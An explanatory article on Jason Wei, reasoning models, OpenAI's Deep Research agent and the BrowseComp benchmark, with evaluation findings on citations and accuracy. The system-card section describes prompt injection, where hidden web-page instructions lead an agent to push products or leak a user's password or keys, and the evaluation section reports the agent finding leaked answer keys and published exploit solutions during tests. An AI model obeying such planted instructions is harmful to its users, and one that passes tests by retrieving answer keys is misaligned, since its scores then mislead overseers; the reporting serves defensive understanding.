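# Jason Wei's work on OpenAI Deep Research and browsing agents

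## Jason Wei and the idea of a browsing agent

Jason Wei is an AI researcher who has worked on language models at Google, OpenAI and Meta. The data company Mercor named him chief scientist in November 2026. At OpenAI he was on the team behind Deep Research, a browsing agent that the company released on 2 February 2025. A browsing agent is an AI system that decides what to search for, open and read on the web to complete a task. Deep Research takes a written request, spends 5 to 30 minutes online and returns a report with citations. Wei is also first author on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that researchers use to compare browsing agents. He has argued that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, a claim he calls verifier's law.

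Browsing agents came out of research on getting language models to reason. Wei's career follows that research closely enough to serve as an introduction to it.

### Chain of thought

Jason Wei worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, from October 2020 to February 2023, according to *Jason Wei CV*. He started as a resident and left as a senior research scientist. Language models of that period learned mainly by predicting the next word of a text. In *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, lecture slides from late 2024, Wei offers an explanation for why such a simple task teaches a model so much: to finish "3 + 8 + 4 =" correctly, a model needs arithmetic, and to finish a film review, it needs some grasp of whether the reviewer enjoyed the film.

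He also shows where the exercise fails. He asks his audience to pretend to be ChatGPT and immediately give the square of ((8 − 2) × 3 + 4)³ / 8, without any working. The calculation is easy with pencil and paper. The bracket comes to 22, its cube is 10,648, dividing that by 8 gives 1,331, and the square of 1,331 is 1,771,561. But a model that has to give the answer as its next word can't write out these steps, and it gets about as much computation for this problem as for naming the capital of California.

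Wei and eight co-authors presented chain-of-thought prompting in a 2022 paper. The user writes a prompt with a few solved examples, including their intermediate steps, followed by a new question. The model then writes its own steps, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新浪科技, in *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026), the method does not change the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), and the gains appear in models that are large enough.

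That headline calls Wei the "father" of chain of thought. On his own homepage Wei made a smaller claim, that his work "popularized" the technique. He used the same verb for two other lines of research from his Google years: instruction tuning, which means further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, and emergent phenomena, meaning abilities that appear rather suddenly as models grow. (His slides give an example of the latter. Asked to translate a sentence into Spanish, two smaller models in a family repeat the English, and the next size up translates it.)

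### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

In the same slides, Wei points out a limit of prompting. A model trained on the internet imitates the reasoning people publish there, which is mostly tidy and finished. People seldom write down the approaches that failed or how they noticed the failure. Solving hard problems requires thinking through each step, including failed attempts, and a few examples in a prompt will not reliably produce that kind of reasoning.

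OpenAI's response was to train for it. Wei had moved there in February 2023, and in 2024 he worked on o1, the company's first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through training, to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. The method is reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has published few particulars of how it applied the method to o1, but in general it goes like this:

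1. Developers take a model that already predicts text well and give it a problem whose answer they can check.
2. The model produces a number of attempts, each with its own chain of thought and final answer.
3. A program, or sometimes a second model, scores the attempts.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the kind of text in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely, and the developers repeat the process over a great many problems.

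Nobody has to write the reasoning by hand. If attempts that include a double-check or abandon a bad approach early reach correct answers more often, those behaviors become more common. The third step is the hardest because it requires a way to tell good answers from bad. Wei's slides mention crosswords and sudoku as problems that are easier to check than to solve, an observation he later developed into verifier's law.

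In a July 2025 social media post quoted by VCPost (2025), Wei drew a life lesson from the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. He described the reinforcement learning ideal of staying "on-policy", which means learning from one's own attempts instead of copying someone else's. Imitation is necessary at first, he wrote, but "beating the teacher requires walking your own path". To train a browsing agent this way, developers need tasks and a way to score the results, but not a record of an expert's every click.

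OpenAI's published credits for o1 list Wei among 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research and list seven other people under leadership. In his own slides, Wei describes o1 as "work of most of the company".

### Test-time compute

Developers can get better answers from a model by using more compute to train it. If the model can write either a short or a long chain of thought, they can also use more compute while it works on a question. Researchers call this test-time compute (or inference compute). As a rough estimate, each word or word fragment takes one pass through the network, so writing a thousand of them before the answer takes about a thousand times as much compute as answering in one.

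Game-playing programs benefited from extra computation at decision time before language models did. Slides for a lecture in Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, compare the Go program AlphaGo Zero with and without search during play; only the full system, with search, is superhuman. The lecturer then asks whether language models have any general way to use more computation when answering, and the first method on the following slides is chain-of-thought prompting, from Wei's 2022 paper. I think this is a fair account of the paper's place in the history of the field, because prompting showed that extra written steps could help, and o1 turned the length of those steps into something developers could train and scale.

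However, more computation does not supply missing facts. A model without web access can reason at length about who won a village council seat in 1987 and still be unable to determine the answer.

### What changes when the model can browse

Near the end of the 2024 slides, Wei imagines asking an AI for the code, documentation and research paper on the best way to make AI safe. The AI first researches all the existing literature, then analyses data, then runs new experiments, a process that might take anywhere from seconds to months. Wei also lists areas where he expects progress, including tool use and models that cite their sources. OpenAI released Deep Research within a few months.

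Mechanically, the addition is small. Besides ordinary text, the model can now write commands to run a search, open a page or run code. Ordinary software carries out each command and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model reasons about the new material, issues another command, and continues until it writes its answer. If a search turns up nothing useful, the model can back out and try different words, just as it can abandon a failed line of algebra.

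The important distinction is whether a programmer or the model chooses the next step. A programmer can make a language model follow a fixed sequence (search, summarise the top results, write), and the product will look much like an agent from outside. In the interview that Sequoia Capital published as *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Fulford and her colleague Josh Tobin contrast Deep Research with that design, explaining that OpenAI trained the model on the whole task, so the model chooses the order of steps. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) attributes this to the same reinforcement learning methods as o1, applied to tasks that require a browser and Python.

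Reasoning and browsing seem to need each other. On BrowseComp, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, GPT-4o with browsing scored near zero, o1 without browsing scored almost 10 percent, and Deep Research, which has both, scored 51.5 percent. (The comparison is not a clean one, since Deep Research also had training specifically for browsing.)

When a model browses, its test-time compute includes reading pages as well as writing reasoning steps. OpenAI reported that the model did better the more it browsed and thought about what it found. Doing more of both also costs more, and at launch the company limited Pro subscribers to 100 requests a month.

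### Wei's part in Deep Research

OpenAI sorted the people it credited for Deep Research into tiers. It lists Isa Fulford and Zhiqing Sun as research leads, and Wei as one of nine "foundational contributors". The list continues with core contributors, further contributors, a leadership group and everyone who worked on o3, the model OpenAI built the agent on.

The nine names run alphabetically by first name, so Wei's position among them means nothing. OpenAI did not say what each person did or define "foundational". It also listed Hyung Won Chung, a close collaborator of Wei's, as both a foundational and a core contributor, so the tiers may reflect different kinds of work, not just rank. The credits don't show who proposed the product, chose the training tasks or designed the scoring, or how long anyone worked on it. OpenAI also released no detailed information at launch about how it built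 the system, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Agents Go Deep*.

Two other sources narrow down Wei's role a little. The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025), citing Wired, places Wei in the Deep Research group with a focus on reinforcement learning. The paper list on Wei's website groups him with Sun at the head of BrowseComp's ten authors, who also include Fulford and three other foundational contributors. So Wei worked directly with both research leads on measuring browsing agents, whatever he did on building one.

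Other people presented the product. Fulford and Tobin appeared in the launch video with two colleagues, and in May 2025 Fulford and Sun introduced Deep Research at an OpenAI Forum event, as IT Brief New Zealand reported in *OpenAI reveals how deep research transforms inquiry* (2025). This is weak evidence about who did the research, since companies choose presenters for many reasons.

Later descriptions of Wei's role are looser. *Key Ideas in AI in 2025* (Kim, 2025) reproduces speaker notes for a Stanford AI Club talk that credit him with having "helped co-create" o1 and Deep Research. That fits the record if it means he was one of the main contributors on a large team, but it doesn't support calling Deep Research his invention or saying that he led it.

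### To Meta and then Mercor

In July 2025 Wei and Chung left OpenAI for Meta's new superintelligence group (The Decoder mistakenly calls it a "superalignment" team in its headline). They had been colleagues at Google and moved to OpenAI together in 2023. The first reports, including Sherwood News' *Two more top OpenAI researchers defect to Meta*, all relied on Wired's sources, but Wei confirmed the move sixteen months later in his farewell to Meta.

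Their colleagues Hongyu Ren and Shengjia Zhao, both foundational contributors to o1, had gone to Meta shortly before them. Wagner (2025), in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, reported that Meta had named Zhao the group's chief scientist.

Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, announced on 18 November 2026 (China time) that Wei was joining the company as chief scientist. Wei confirmed the move and wrote that he had enjoyed his time at Meta's TBD Lab, where he had spent more than a year. He said he was joining Mercor because data will shape the next frontier as more companies begin to train AI models. 新浪科技 reported both men's statements, as did the Hong Kong outlet now財經 in *AI丨Meta TBD Lab研究員Jason Wei過檔招聘初創Mercor*.

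Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting company that used AI to match people with jobs. It now organises specialists in fields such as finance and law to write realistic tasks, judge models' answers and produce training examples for AI developers. A week before the announcement, it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $750 Million Series D Doubles Valuation to $20 Billion* (2026) lists the intended uses as evaluation, further training of AI systems, and simulated settings where agents can practise complex professional work.

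Reinforcement learning needs a task, a place to attempt it and a score. A short program can score a sudoku, but someone with legal training has to say what a good legal memo contains. Wei has some experience with the second kind of scoring as a co-author of HealthBench, an OpenAI test that grades medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. 新浪科技 described an experiment in which Mercor further trained the open model Qwen3.5-397B and raised its first-attempt success rate on Mercor's own test of professional tasks from 16 to 27 percent.

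Wei held something like the view that data comes next well before he became chief scientist of a data company, a job that gives him an obvious interest in it. In his 2024 slides, he described a shift of research effort towards data and wrote that the field "desperately" needs evaluations. The 2025 essays he lists in *Thoughts* include "Find the right dataset" and "Measurement is all you need". According to Foody, Wei had also been a customer of Mercor's for some years. Foody wants him to build up the company's research team and concentrate on data and evaluation.

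## Deep Research: how it was trained and how well it worked

Deep Research started as a demo. Isa Fulford told Sequoia Capital that she and a colleague, Yash Patil, began the project about a year before the launch, working also with the engineer Thomas Dimson. OpenAI's reasoning models were doing well at maths and science, and the group wanted to try the same training on the kind of online research people do at work. (Her account of these beginnings doesn't mention Wei, one of the project's foundational contributors.)

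### Training on browsing tasks

The team took an early version of o3, the reasoning model OpenAI was preparing to follow o1, and gave it two tools. Zhiqing Sun, who led the research with Fulford, described both in a talk that OpenAI (2025) published as *Deep Research in the OpenAI Forum*. One is a simplified browser in which the model can search, click links and scroll. The other runs Python code, which helps with calculations, charts and large amounts of data. The code runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no internet access.

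According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the product, the team created new sets of browsing tasks to train the model. Some tasks had a known answer, while others were more open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria. A reasoning model graded each response against the answer or the rubric.

Sun gave an example of a training question. It asks for the title of a paper that appeared at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, between 2018 and 2023. The first two authors worked at Google Research, the third at New York University, and the last at both Google Research and Brown University. To answer it, the model might:

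1. write a program to collect the papers from those years;
2. extract the authors' names;
3. search for the authors and work out where each was employed at the time;
4. return the one title that fits.

The grader only has to compare that title with the stored answer. The task is slow to do but quick to check, like the sudoku in Wei's slides.

Nobody prescribes the four steps. As with o1, training reinforces successful attempts, but it also reinforces the searches and code in them. OpenAI reported that this end-to-end training taught the model to plan a search, change course when a page contained something unexpected, and backtrack. Fulford said the team also tried to ensure during training that citations were correct, although the model could still make mistakes or trust a poor source.

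The finished product also uses GPT-4o to ask the user clarifying questions before the research begins, because few people put every requirement into their first message and a vague request could waste half an hour. It uses a version of o3-mini to summarise the chain of thought for the user.

### Why OpenAI didn't script the steps

Josh Tobin had tried the alternative before he rejoined OpenAI, when his startup built scripted agents in which a language model made decisions at certain points. He told Sequoia Capital that this was a quick way to get a prototype but that it broke down in real use. Developers couldn't anticipate every situation the agent would meet, he said, and the models had never been trained on the particular decisions they had to make, only on things that looked similar. His general rule was that in machine learning "you get what you optimize for", so developers should optimise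 for the finished result.

Fulford made a similar argument about research. The next search depends on what the last page contained, and she doubted that anyone could write a script as flexible as what a model learns from practice.

Fulford and Tobin both allowed exceptions. Fulford thought a script made sense for a predictable workflow, and Tobin wanted ordinary code to enforce firm prohibitions, such as a ban on touching a particular database. Tobin also attributed much of the project's success to the quality of its datasets, so by his account end-to-end training was not enough by itself. Neither offered a controlled comparison with a scripted agent built on the same version of o3, and Fulford credited o3 with a lot of the analytical ability. The argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on experience.

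### The launch scores

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The Deep Research model answered 26.6 percent of them correctly, which was then a record. OpenAI's o1 had scored 9.1 percent, but without browsing or Python. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in *We’re in Deep Research* (2025) that the gap therefore doesn't measure reasoning alone. He also quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who cautioned that the exam's makers had picked questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which makes any model released afterwards look better than it is.

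GAIA is a test of practical questions at three levels of difficulty. The questions require browsing, tool use and sometimes reading images. Deep Research scored 67.36 percent with one try per question and 72.57 percent when OpenAI combined 64 tries into a consensus answer. The previous best was 63.64 percent, so the lead on a single try was fairly small. By the Forum talk, less than two months later, other systems had posted higher scores.

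OpenAI found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, so it blocked several websites during the test. An agent that searches the web can find an answer key even if its developers kept the key out of its training data. The system card describes the same problem in hacking contests, where the model must break into a deliberately weak system to obtain a secret string. Sometimes the model found a published solution containing the string. Other cases were harder to classify, such as when it came across a partial write-up without looking for one.

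OpenAI also ran an internal test in which experts in fields such as law, finance and engineering rated the model's answers to difficult tasks. It compared the pass rate, the share of answers the experts found satisfactory, with estimates of each task's economic value and the hours a person would need. Pass rate correlated more strongly with economic value than with hours. The company concluded that the tasks that are difficult for models differ from those that take people a long time. As a hypothetical example, an analyst might need two days to copy one figure from each of 200 company filings, though no step is hard, but only ten minutes to decide which of two conflicting filings to believe, a judgment that draws on years of experience. Both estimates involve some guesswork, and outsiders can't rerun the test.

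### Admitted limits and the system card

At launch, OpenAI listed three main weaknesses. The model sometimes invented facts or drew wrong inferences, though less often than earlier ChatGPT models in the company's own tests. It could mistake rumour for authoritative information. It was also poorly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence didn't match how often it was right.

A result in the system card illustrates the third problem. On a test designed to detect stereotyping, Deep Research chose the right answer 95 percent of the time when the question had a clear one. On ambiguous questions, where the right response was often "Unknown", its accuracy fell to 63 percent. OpenAI found that the model chose "Unknown" much less often than it should have.

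Browsing also brought new risks. The card discusses prompt injection at length. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page and the model follows them instead of the user's. The attacker might want the model to recommend a particular product, or to open a web address containing the user's password or access key, which would send the secret to whoever runs the site. OpenAI trained the model to resist such instructions and barred the system from constructing arbitrary web addresses, a fixed rule of the kind Tobin recommended. In text-only tests, 1.5 to 4 percent of attacks worked on a version without the safeguards. With them, four of the five types of attack never worked and the fifth worked once in 197 attempts. OpenAI warned that real attackers would probably be more sophisticated.

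Privacy was another concern, since an agent can combine scattered facts about a person into a profile that no single page contains. OpenAI updated its rules on personal data, trained the model to refuse more requests for such profiles, and added a blocklist.

The company also assessed the potential for catastrophic misuse and rated Deep Research "medium" in all four categories it tracked: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Medium was the highest rating its rules allowed for a released model, and no earlier OpenAI model had received it for cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded in the card that Deep Research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that the company's models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

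All of this came out on 25 February, more than three weeks after the release. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, complained at launch that there was no system card or even a brief discussion of red teaming (testing by people who try to make a model misbehave). Mowshowitz thought the omission went against the spirit of commitments AI companies had made to governments at the White House and in Seoul.

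OpenAI replied on 3 February that it had tested the model for safety and reviewed it internally, and would publish the card when it opened the product to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. Mowshowitz understood the company to mean that a release limited to the $200 Pro plan didn't trigger its duty to disclose, and he objected that anyone could pay $200. OpenAI published the card on the day Plus users got access, as it had said it would. By then, paying customers had been using a model with a new level of cybersecurity risk for three weeks, while outsiders couldn't examine the tests behind the rating.

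### What outside readers found

The journalist Timothy B. Lee ran one of the more careful early tests, described in *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* (Lee, 2025). Nineteen readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, each sent him a hard question from their own field. He sent each of them two reports, one from OpenAI and one from Google's product of the same name, without revealing which was which. Sixteen preferred OpenAI's. Seven put it at or near the level of an experienced professional, and most thought a person would need at least ten hours to produce something comparable.

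One of the seven was a retired architect, Rick Wolnitzek, who asked for a building code checklist for a large school. Deep Research worked for 28 minutes, consulted 21 sources and wrote 15,000 words. Some of the standards it needed were behind a paywall, so it found public documents from Arkansas, Nevada, California and Washington state that summarised parts of them. The searching is impressive, but building rules vary from place to place, so someone using the checklist would still have to compare it with the code that applies to the site. An antitrust lawyer in the test liked her report but wanted the tool connected to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the commercial databases where lawyers find more obscure rulings.

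Free sources can be poor in quality as well as incomplete. Mowshowitz quotes a litigant, Steve Sokolowski, who asked Deep Research to argue the other side of his lawsuit. Many of the arguments were weak because they came from Reddit and from articles that law firms publish to attract clients. The model did much better when it worked from the text of actual cases.

Lee's readers judged whole reports, and a reader can easily miss what a report leaves out. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) describes six queries to which its researchers already knew the answers. Asked for the best score on a cybersecurity benchmark, Deep Research confidently gave 17.5 percent instead of 34.5. Asked for a table of one company's security products, it listed 34 of a possible 45 with no sign that any were missing, and 118 of the table's 170 cells were correct. Six queries presented as "strange failures"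 can't establish an error rate, but they show a kind of error that checking the references won't catch. Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, also worried about facts that the tool's searches never turned up. Fulford acknowledged in the Forum talk that if a user asked for research on 50 things, the model might cover only 10.

FutureSearch then built a larger test, which Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) presented in *Deep Research Bench*. It used frozen copies of web pages so that changes to the live web couldn't affect the comparison. Within months of Deep Research's launch, a general model with search had overtaken it. FutureSearch's *A guide for LLM assisted web research* reports that ChatGPT running o3 with ordinary web search did better than every other product, including those sold as research tools, but was still clearly worse than a skilled person.

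These comparisons don't prove the case for end-to-end training either. Google's tool gathered its documents before writing, a more rigid design than OpenAI's, but Lee couldn't tell whether its reports were worse because of this design or because of a weaker underlying model.

### Whether the citations hold up

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 4,121 links from OpenAI Deep Research reports and found that 10.1 percent were dead. Most of the dead links had a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had once led to real pages. The rest, 3.5 percent of all the links, had no archived copy and were probably invented. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent, that figure was 13.3 percent. These figures are estimates because the archive is incomplete. The problem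 looks fixable, since the share of dead links in three newer search models' answers fell below 1 percent when the researchers gave the models a link-checking tool.

A working link may not support the sentence that cites it, and this is harder to check. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to several products, split the answers into individual statements, and had a language model judge which sources supported which statements. For the version they label GPT-5 Deep Research, 79.1 percent of citations pointed to a source that supported the statement, and 12.5 percent of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. It did best among the research agents on both measures, but 54.7 percent of its answers to debate questions gave only one side. The grading model's judgments of whether a source supported a claim correlated only moderately with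 those of human annotators (0.62), so small differences between products mean little.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) used an AI agent to check whether the statements themselves were true. An average OpenAI report contained about 46 checkable statements, of which 35 were right, fewer than 3 were wrong and about 8 couldn't be confirmed either way. Unsupported claims were more common than false ones in all nine systems tested. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a claim that was partly right but badly sourced. An OpenAI report referred to work by a researcher named Kulkarni, who had published on the topic, but the paper wasn't among the references.

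More searching may make this worse. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in their own research agent. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked, but the cited page supported the claim only 39 to 77 percent of the time. When they raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the support rate fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

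OpenAI had found that Deep Research did better the more it browsed. Both results can be true, because OpenAI measured whether an expert accepted the answer, while Onweller and colleagues measured whether each cited page backed up each claim. A long search can find the right answer but leave the model with so much material that it attaches facts to the wrong pages. Onweller and colleagues also scored strictly, treating a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and they used a language model as the grader. The 17 percent figure therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate for OpenAI's product.

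Some of the problems may arise when an agent writes up its findings. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors through systems in which several agents share the research and a coordinating agent writes the report. Weaker models made things up at every stage, while the main problem with stronger models was the coordinator's citations. OpenAI's original Deep Research was a single model with tools, so the finding may not apply to it directly.

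Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) wrote 70 management consulting tasks for *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, with deliberate traps in the source files, such as inconsistent units or a footnote that contradicted the main text. Former consultants graded the answers. To pass, an answer had to meet at least 80 percent of the task's specific checks and average at least 2.5 out of 3 on a quality rubric, with no zeros. OpenAI's o3-deep-research passed on 15.7 percent of tasks. Agents from Anthropic and Google each passed on 12.9 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful. The OpenAI agent made calculation errors that spread through the rest of the answer in 37 of its 70 responses.

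This result is much less favorable than Lee's, but he asked readers how a report compared with a professional's work, while the consultants asked whether a client could use it. The pass rate is also low partly because the tasks were designed to catch careless work. Only one consultant scored each answer, though a second reviewed the scores.

Rankings of different companies' agents should also be treated with some caution. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, ranks Perplexity's own research agent above OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's in every domain. In *DeepResearchEval*'s fact check, however, Perplexity had the lowest accuracy of the systems listed, at 59 percent compared with OpenAI's 76 percent.

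### Later versions

In April 2025 OpenAI added a cheaper version of Deep Research based on o4-mini, another reasoning model, which let the company give free users 5 requests a month and Pro users 250. ChatGPT agent followed in July. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combines the abilities of Deep Research with those of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that carried out tasks in a visual browser, and adds a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. The original Deep Research remained available separately.

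In February 2026 OpenAI let users connect Deep Research to other apps and data sources, restrict its searches to sites they trust, and interrupt it to change the request. These features address some of the early complaints. A firm that pays for a legal database may be able to connect it, and a doctor can limit the search to medical journals. The doctor would still need to check whether the cited article supports the claim.

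## BrowseComp: a test of finding hard-to-find facts

Lee's readers and Asthana and colleagues' consultants had to judge long answers. In Wei's tests at OpenAI, the answer to each question is a single short fact, which is much quicker to grade.

### SimpleQA

Wei's first test of this kind was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human trainers wrote each question and answer, gave a web page as evidence, and kept the question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). A second trainer then answered it independently, and the team dropped the question if the two trainers disagreed. After a third trainer answered a sample of 1,000 questions, the team estimated that about 3 percent of the set was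 faulty, for instance because reputable websites gave different dates for the same event.

Answering from memory, GPT-4o got 38.2 percent of the questions right and o1-preview 42.7 percent. The test also records when a model declines to answer, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on 35 percent of questions and GPT-4o on 1 percent. To reward models for declining when unsure, Wei and colleagues suggested giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for none and −p for a wrong one. A model with probability q of being right can then expect q − p(1 − q) points from answering, which is positive only if q is above p/(1 + p). With p = 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure. None of the tested models was right on 90 percent of the questions it attempted, and the models consistently overstated their confidence when asked for it.

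A browser removes most of SimpleQA's difficulty. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and a question that names an award and a year is already a good search query. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, models with fast browsing tools, such as GPT-4o, had saturated SimpleQA, meaning that their scores were too close to the top to distinguish them.

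### Writing a question backwards

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. The trainers who wrote its questions started from a fact and worked backwards, combining several of its traits, each shared by many other things, into a question. The answer had to be short, indisputable and unlikely to change. The trainers then checked that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), o1 and an early version of Deep Research all failed, and that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for any of five Google searches. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes to answer.

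*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) works through a real example. The question asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors. One was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another holds a PhD.

A searcher who has only the question must consider every three-author paper that touches on food and culture. The phrases in the question are too general to be useful search terms, and ordinary search engines can't filter papers by where an author once taught. The searcher has to guess a food, find papers about it and look up their authors, which could mean checking 600 careers for a shortlist of 200 papers.

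Someone who already has the answer, a paper on the science of bread, can check it in a few minutes using three web pages. The paper's abstract, dated 17 May 2023, connects bread with history and ritual. A college staff page lists one author as an assistant professor in West Bengal, and an Irish research institute's page lists another author's doctorate. The grader doesn't need to check these pages because the title is on file.

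However, the quick check confirms only that the bread paper fits the clues. A second paper might also fit, since "holds a PhD" excludes hardly any academic authors, and a model that answered with that paper would score zero. To be certain that no second answer exists, the trainer would have to search all the candidates, which is the work the question makes difficult.

This fault can be common. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) used the same backwards method to write the questions for *BrowseComp-ZH* in Chinese, since translated questions often turn into easy keyword searches or don't suit the sites that Chinese users rely on. After they removed questions that a colleague could answer within ten minutes using a search engine, 404 were left. They then ran several AI agents on these and had people check whether any of the agents' different answers also fit. They removed 115 questions, or 28 percent,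 as ambiguous. The share in BrowseComp may be much lower, but the trainers' checks that InfoQ describes mostly test difficulty.

Deep Research scored highest on the remaining 289 questions, at 42.9 percent. ByteDance's Doubao scored 26.0 percent in its deep search mode, and many models without search scored below 10 percent.

### From half to nine in ten

Deep Research solved about half of the BrowseComp questions at release. The trainers had selected questions that an early version of it failed, so the result shows improvement between versions. Part of the gain may be luck, because a model that fails a question once will sometimes succeed on another try.

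OpenAI's scores have since risen to 77.9 percent in December 2025 and 90.1 percent in April 2026, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 91.5 percent for Astra, 90.8 for Claude Opus 5, 90.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4 for Claude Fable 5. The top three are too close to rank with confidence, because a score near 91 percent on a test of 1,266 questions has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. The gap between Astra and Opus 5 is about nine questions.

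Teams of agents do slightly better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports 92.2 percent for four copies of Sol working in parallel, and Steel.dev cites Anthropic's figure of 93.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5 in a multi-agent setup. Models that anyone can download are close behind. Moonshot AI reported 91.2 percent for Kimi K3, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported 84.0 percent for AREX-2, a much smaller model.

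BrowseComp is therefore approaching the point SimpleQA had reached when OpenAI replaced it. Astra missed about 108 questions. If 3 percent of BrowseComp's questions are faulty, as in SimpleQA, that would be 38 questions, and a model might be marked wrong on many of them for giving a good answer.

### How much depends on the search engine

A BrowseComp score depends on the whole system, including the search engine, the limit on computing and the software that manages the model's working memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored 78.6 percent with one method of clearing old material from that memory and 69.0 percent with another, according to Steel.dev. The web also changes, so teams testing a month apart aren't searching the same pages.

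BrowseComp-Plus removes some of these differences by giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents. In the first version of the paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe giving OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asking for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. The team also added misleading documents, which they found by splitting each question into about seven simpler searches. The final benchmark has 100,195 documents and 830 of the original 1,266 questions.

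The other 436 questions may still be sound. For 261 of them, o3 returned no usable evidence or the team couldn't download a page. Astra's score of 91.5 percent is about 1,158 correct answers, so it must have matched the stored answer on at least 328 of the 436, even if it got all 830 verified questions right.

Chen and colleagues then changed the retriever, the part of a search engine that picks documents, and kept the models the same. One retriever, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The other, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a neural network that represents texts as lists of numbers, so it can match a query to a document that makes the same point in different words. Switching from BM25 to Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9 to 70.1 percent and Claude Opus 4's from 15.5 to 36.1 percent. GPT-5 also made slightly fewer searches.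 In the 2026 version, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 59.9 percent with Google's search.

The 14-point gain for GPT-5 is more than three times the gap between the best and worst models in OpenAI's September table. A company could raise its BrowseComp score considerably by improving its search engine without improving the model. The product would still be better, but the score is therefore a poor guide to which model reasons best.

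Outside tests that hold more of the system constant are therefore useful. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, tested four of them with four search providers in August 2026. Its best result was 89.0 percent, from Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and up to 25 turns. The margin of error, 86.2 to 91.3 percent, includes the 90.8 percent in OpenAI's table. So the very high scores don't depend on a lab's private tools.

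Another experiment supports the claim that BrowseComp tests the ability to find information. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, answered 14.6 percent of questions correctly when it searched with BM25, and 93.5 percent when Chen and colleagues gave it the supporting documents.

Persistent searching helps models find these facts. With the better retriever, the open model gpt-oss-20B made about 2 searches per question at its lowest reasoning setting and 24 at its highest, and its accuracy rose from 13.4 to 34.6 percent. Its calibration also improved, but the larger gpt-oss-120B was about equally overconfident at every setting.

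A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web, so a good retriever probably looks better on it than it would on the web. When the team added general web pages to reach 9.8 million documents, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B with the better retriever fell from 10.4 to 7.1 percent. They tried this only with two weak agents, so the effect on a strong one is unclear. *CORE* (2026) uses a newer adaptation of the questions with 553 million documents.

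### When the sources disagree

BrowseComp's answers have to be indisputable and stable, so the test is a poor measure of how well models handle questions on which websites conflict or go out of date. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for which a Google search returns misleading, contradictory or useless results. Its hardest set, Seal-0, has 111 questions that several models got wrong in all of 10 to 15 attempts. OpenAI's o3 answered 14.4 percent of them correctly, and GPT-5 answered 43.2 percent.

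Search can make a model less accurate. On SealQA's larger set of 254 questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4 percent without search and 11.0 percent with search results in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that the same model's score on their Chinese questions fell from 23.2 to 7.6 percent when they turned on web search. With search, o3 correctly answered 39.2 percent of the SealQA questions whose answers never change, but only 17.2 percent of those whose answers usually change within a year.

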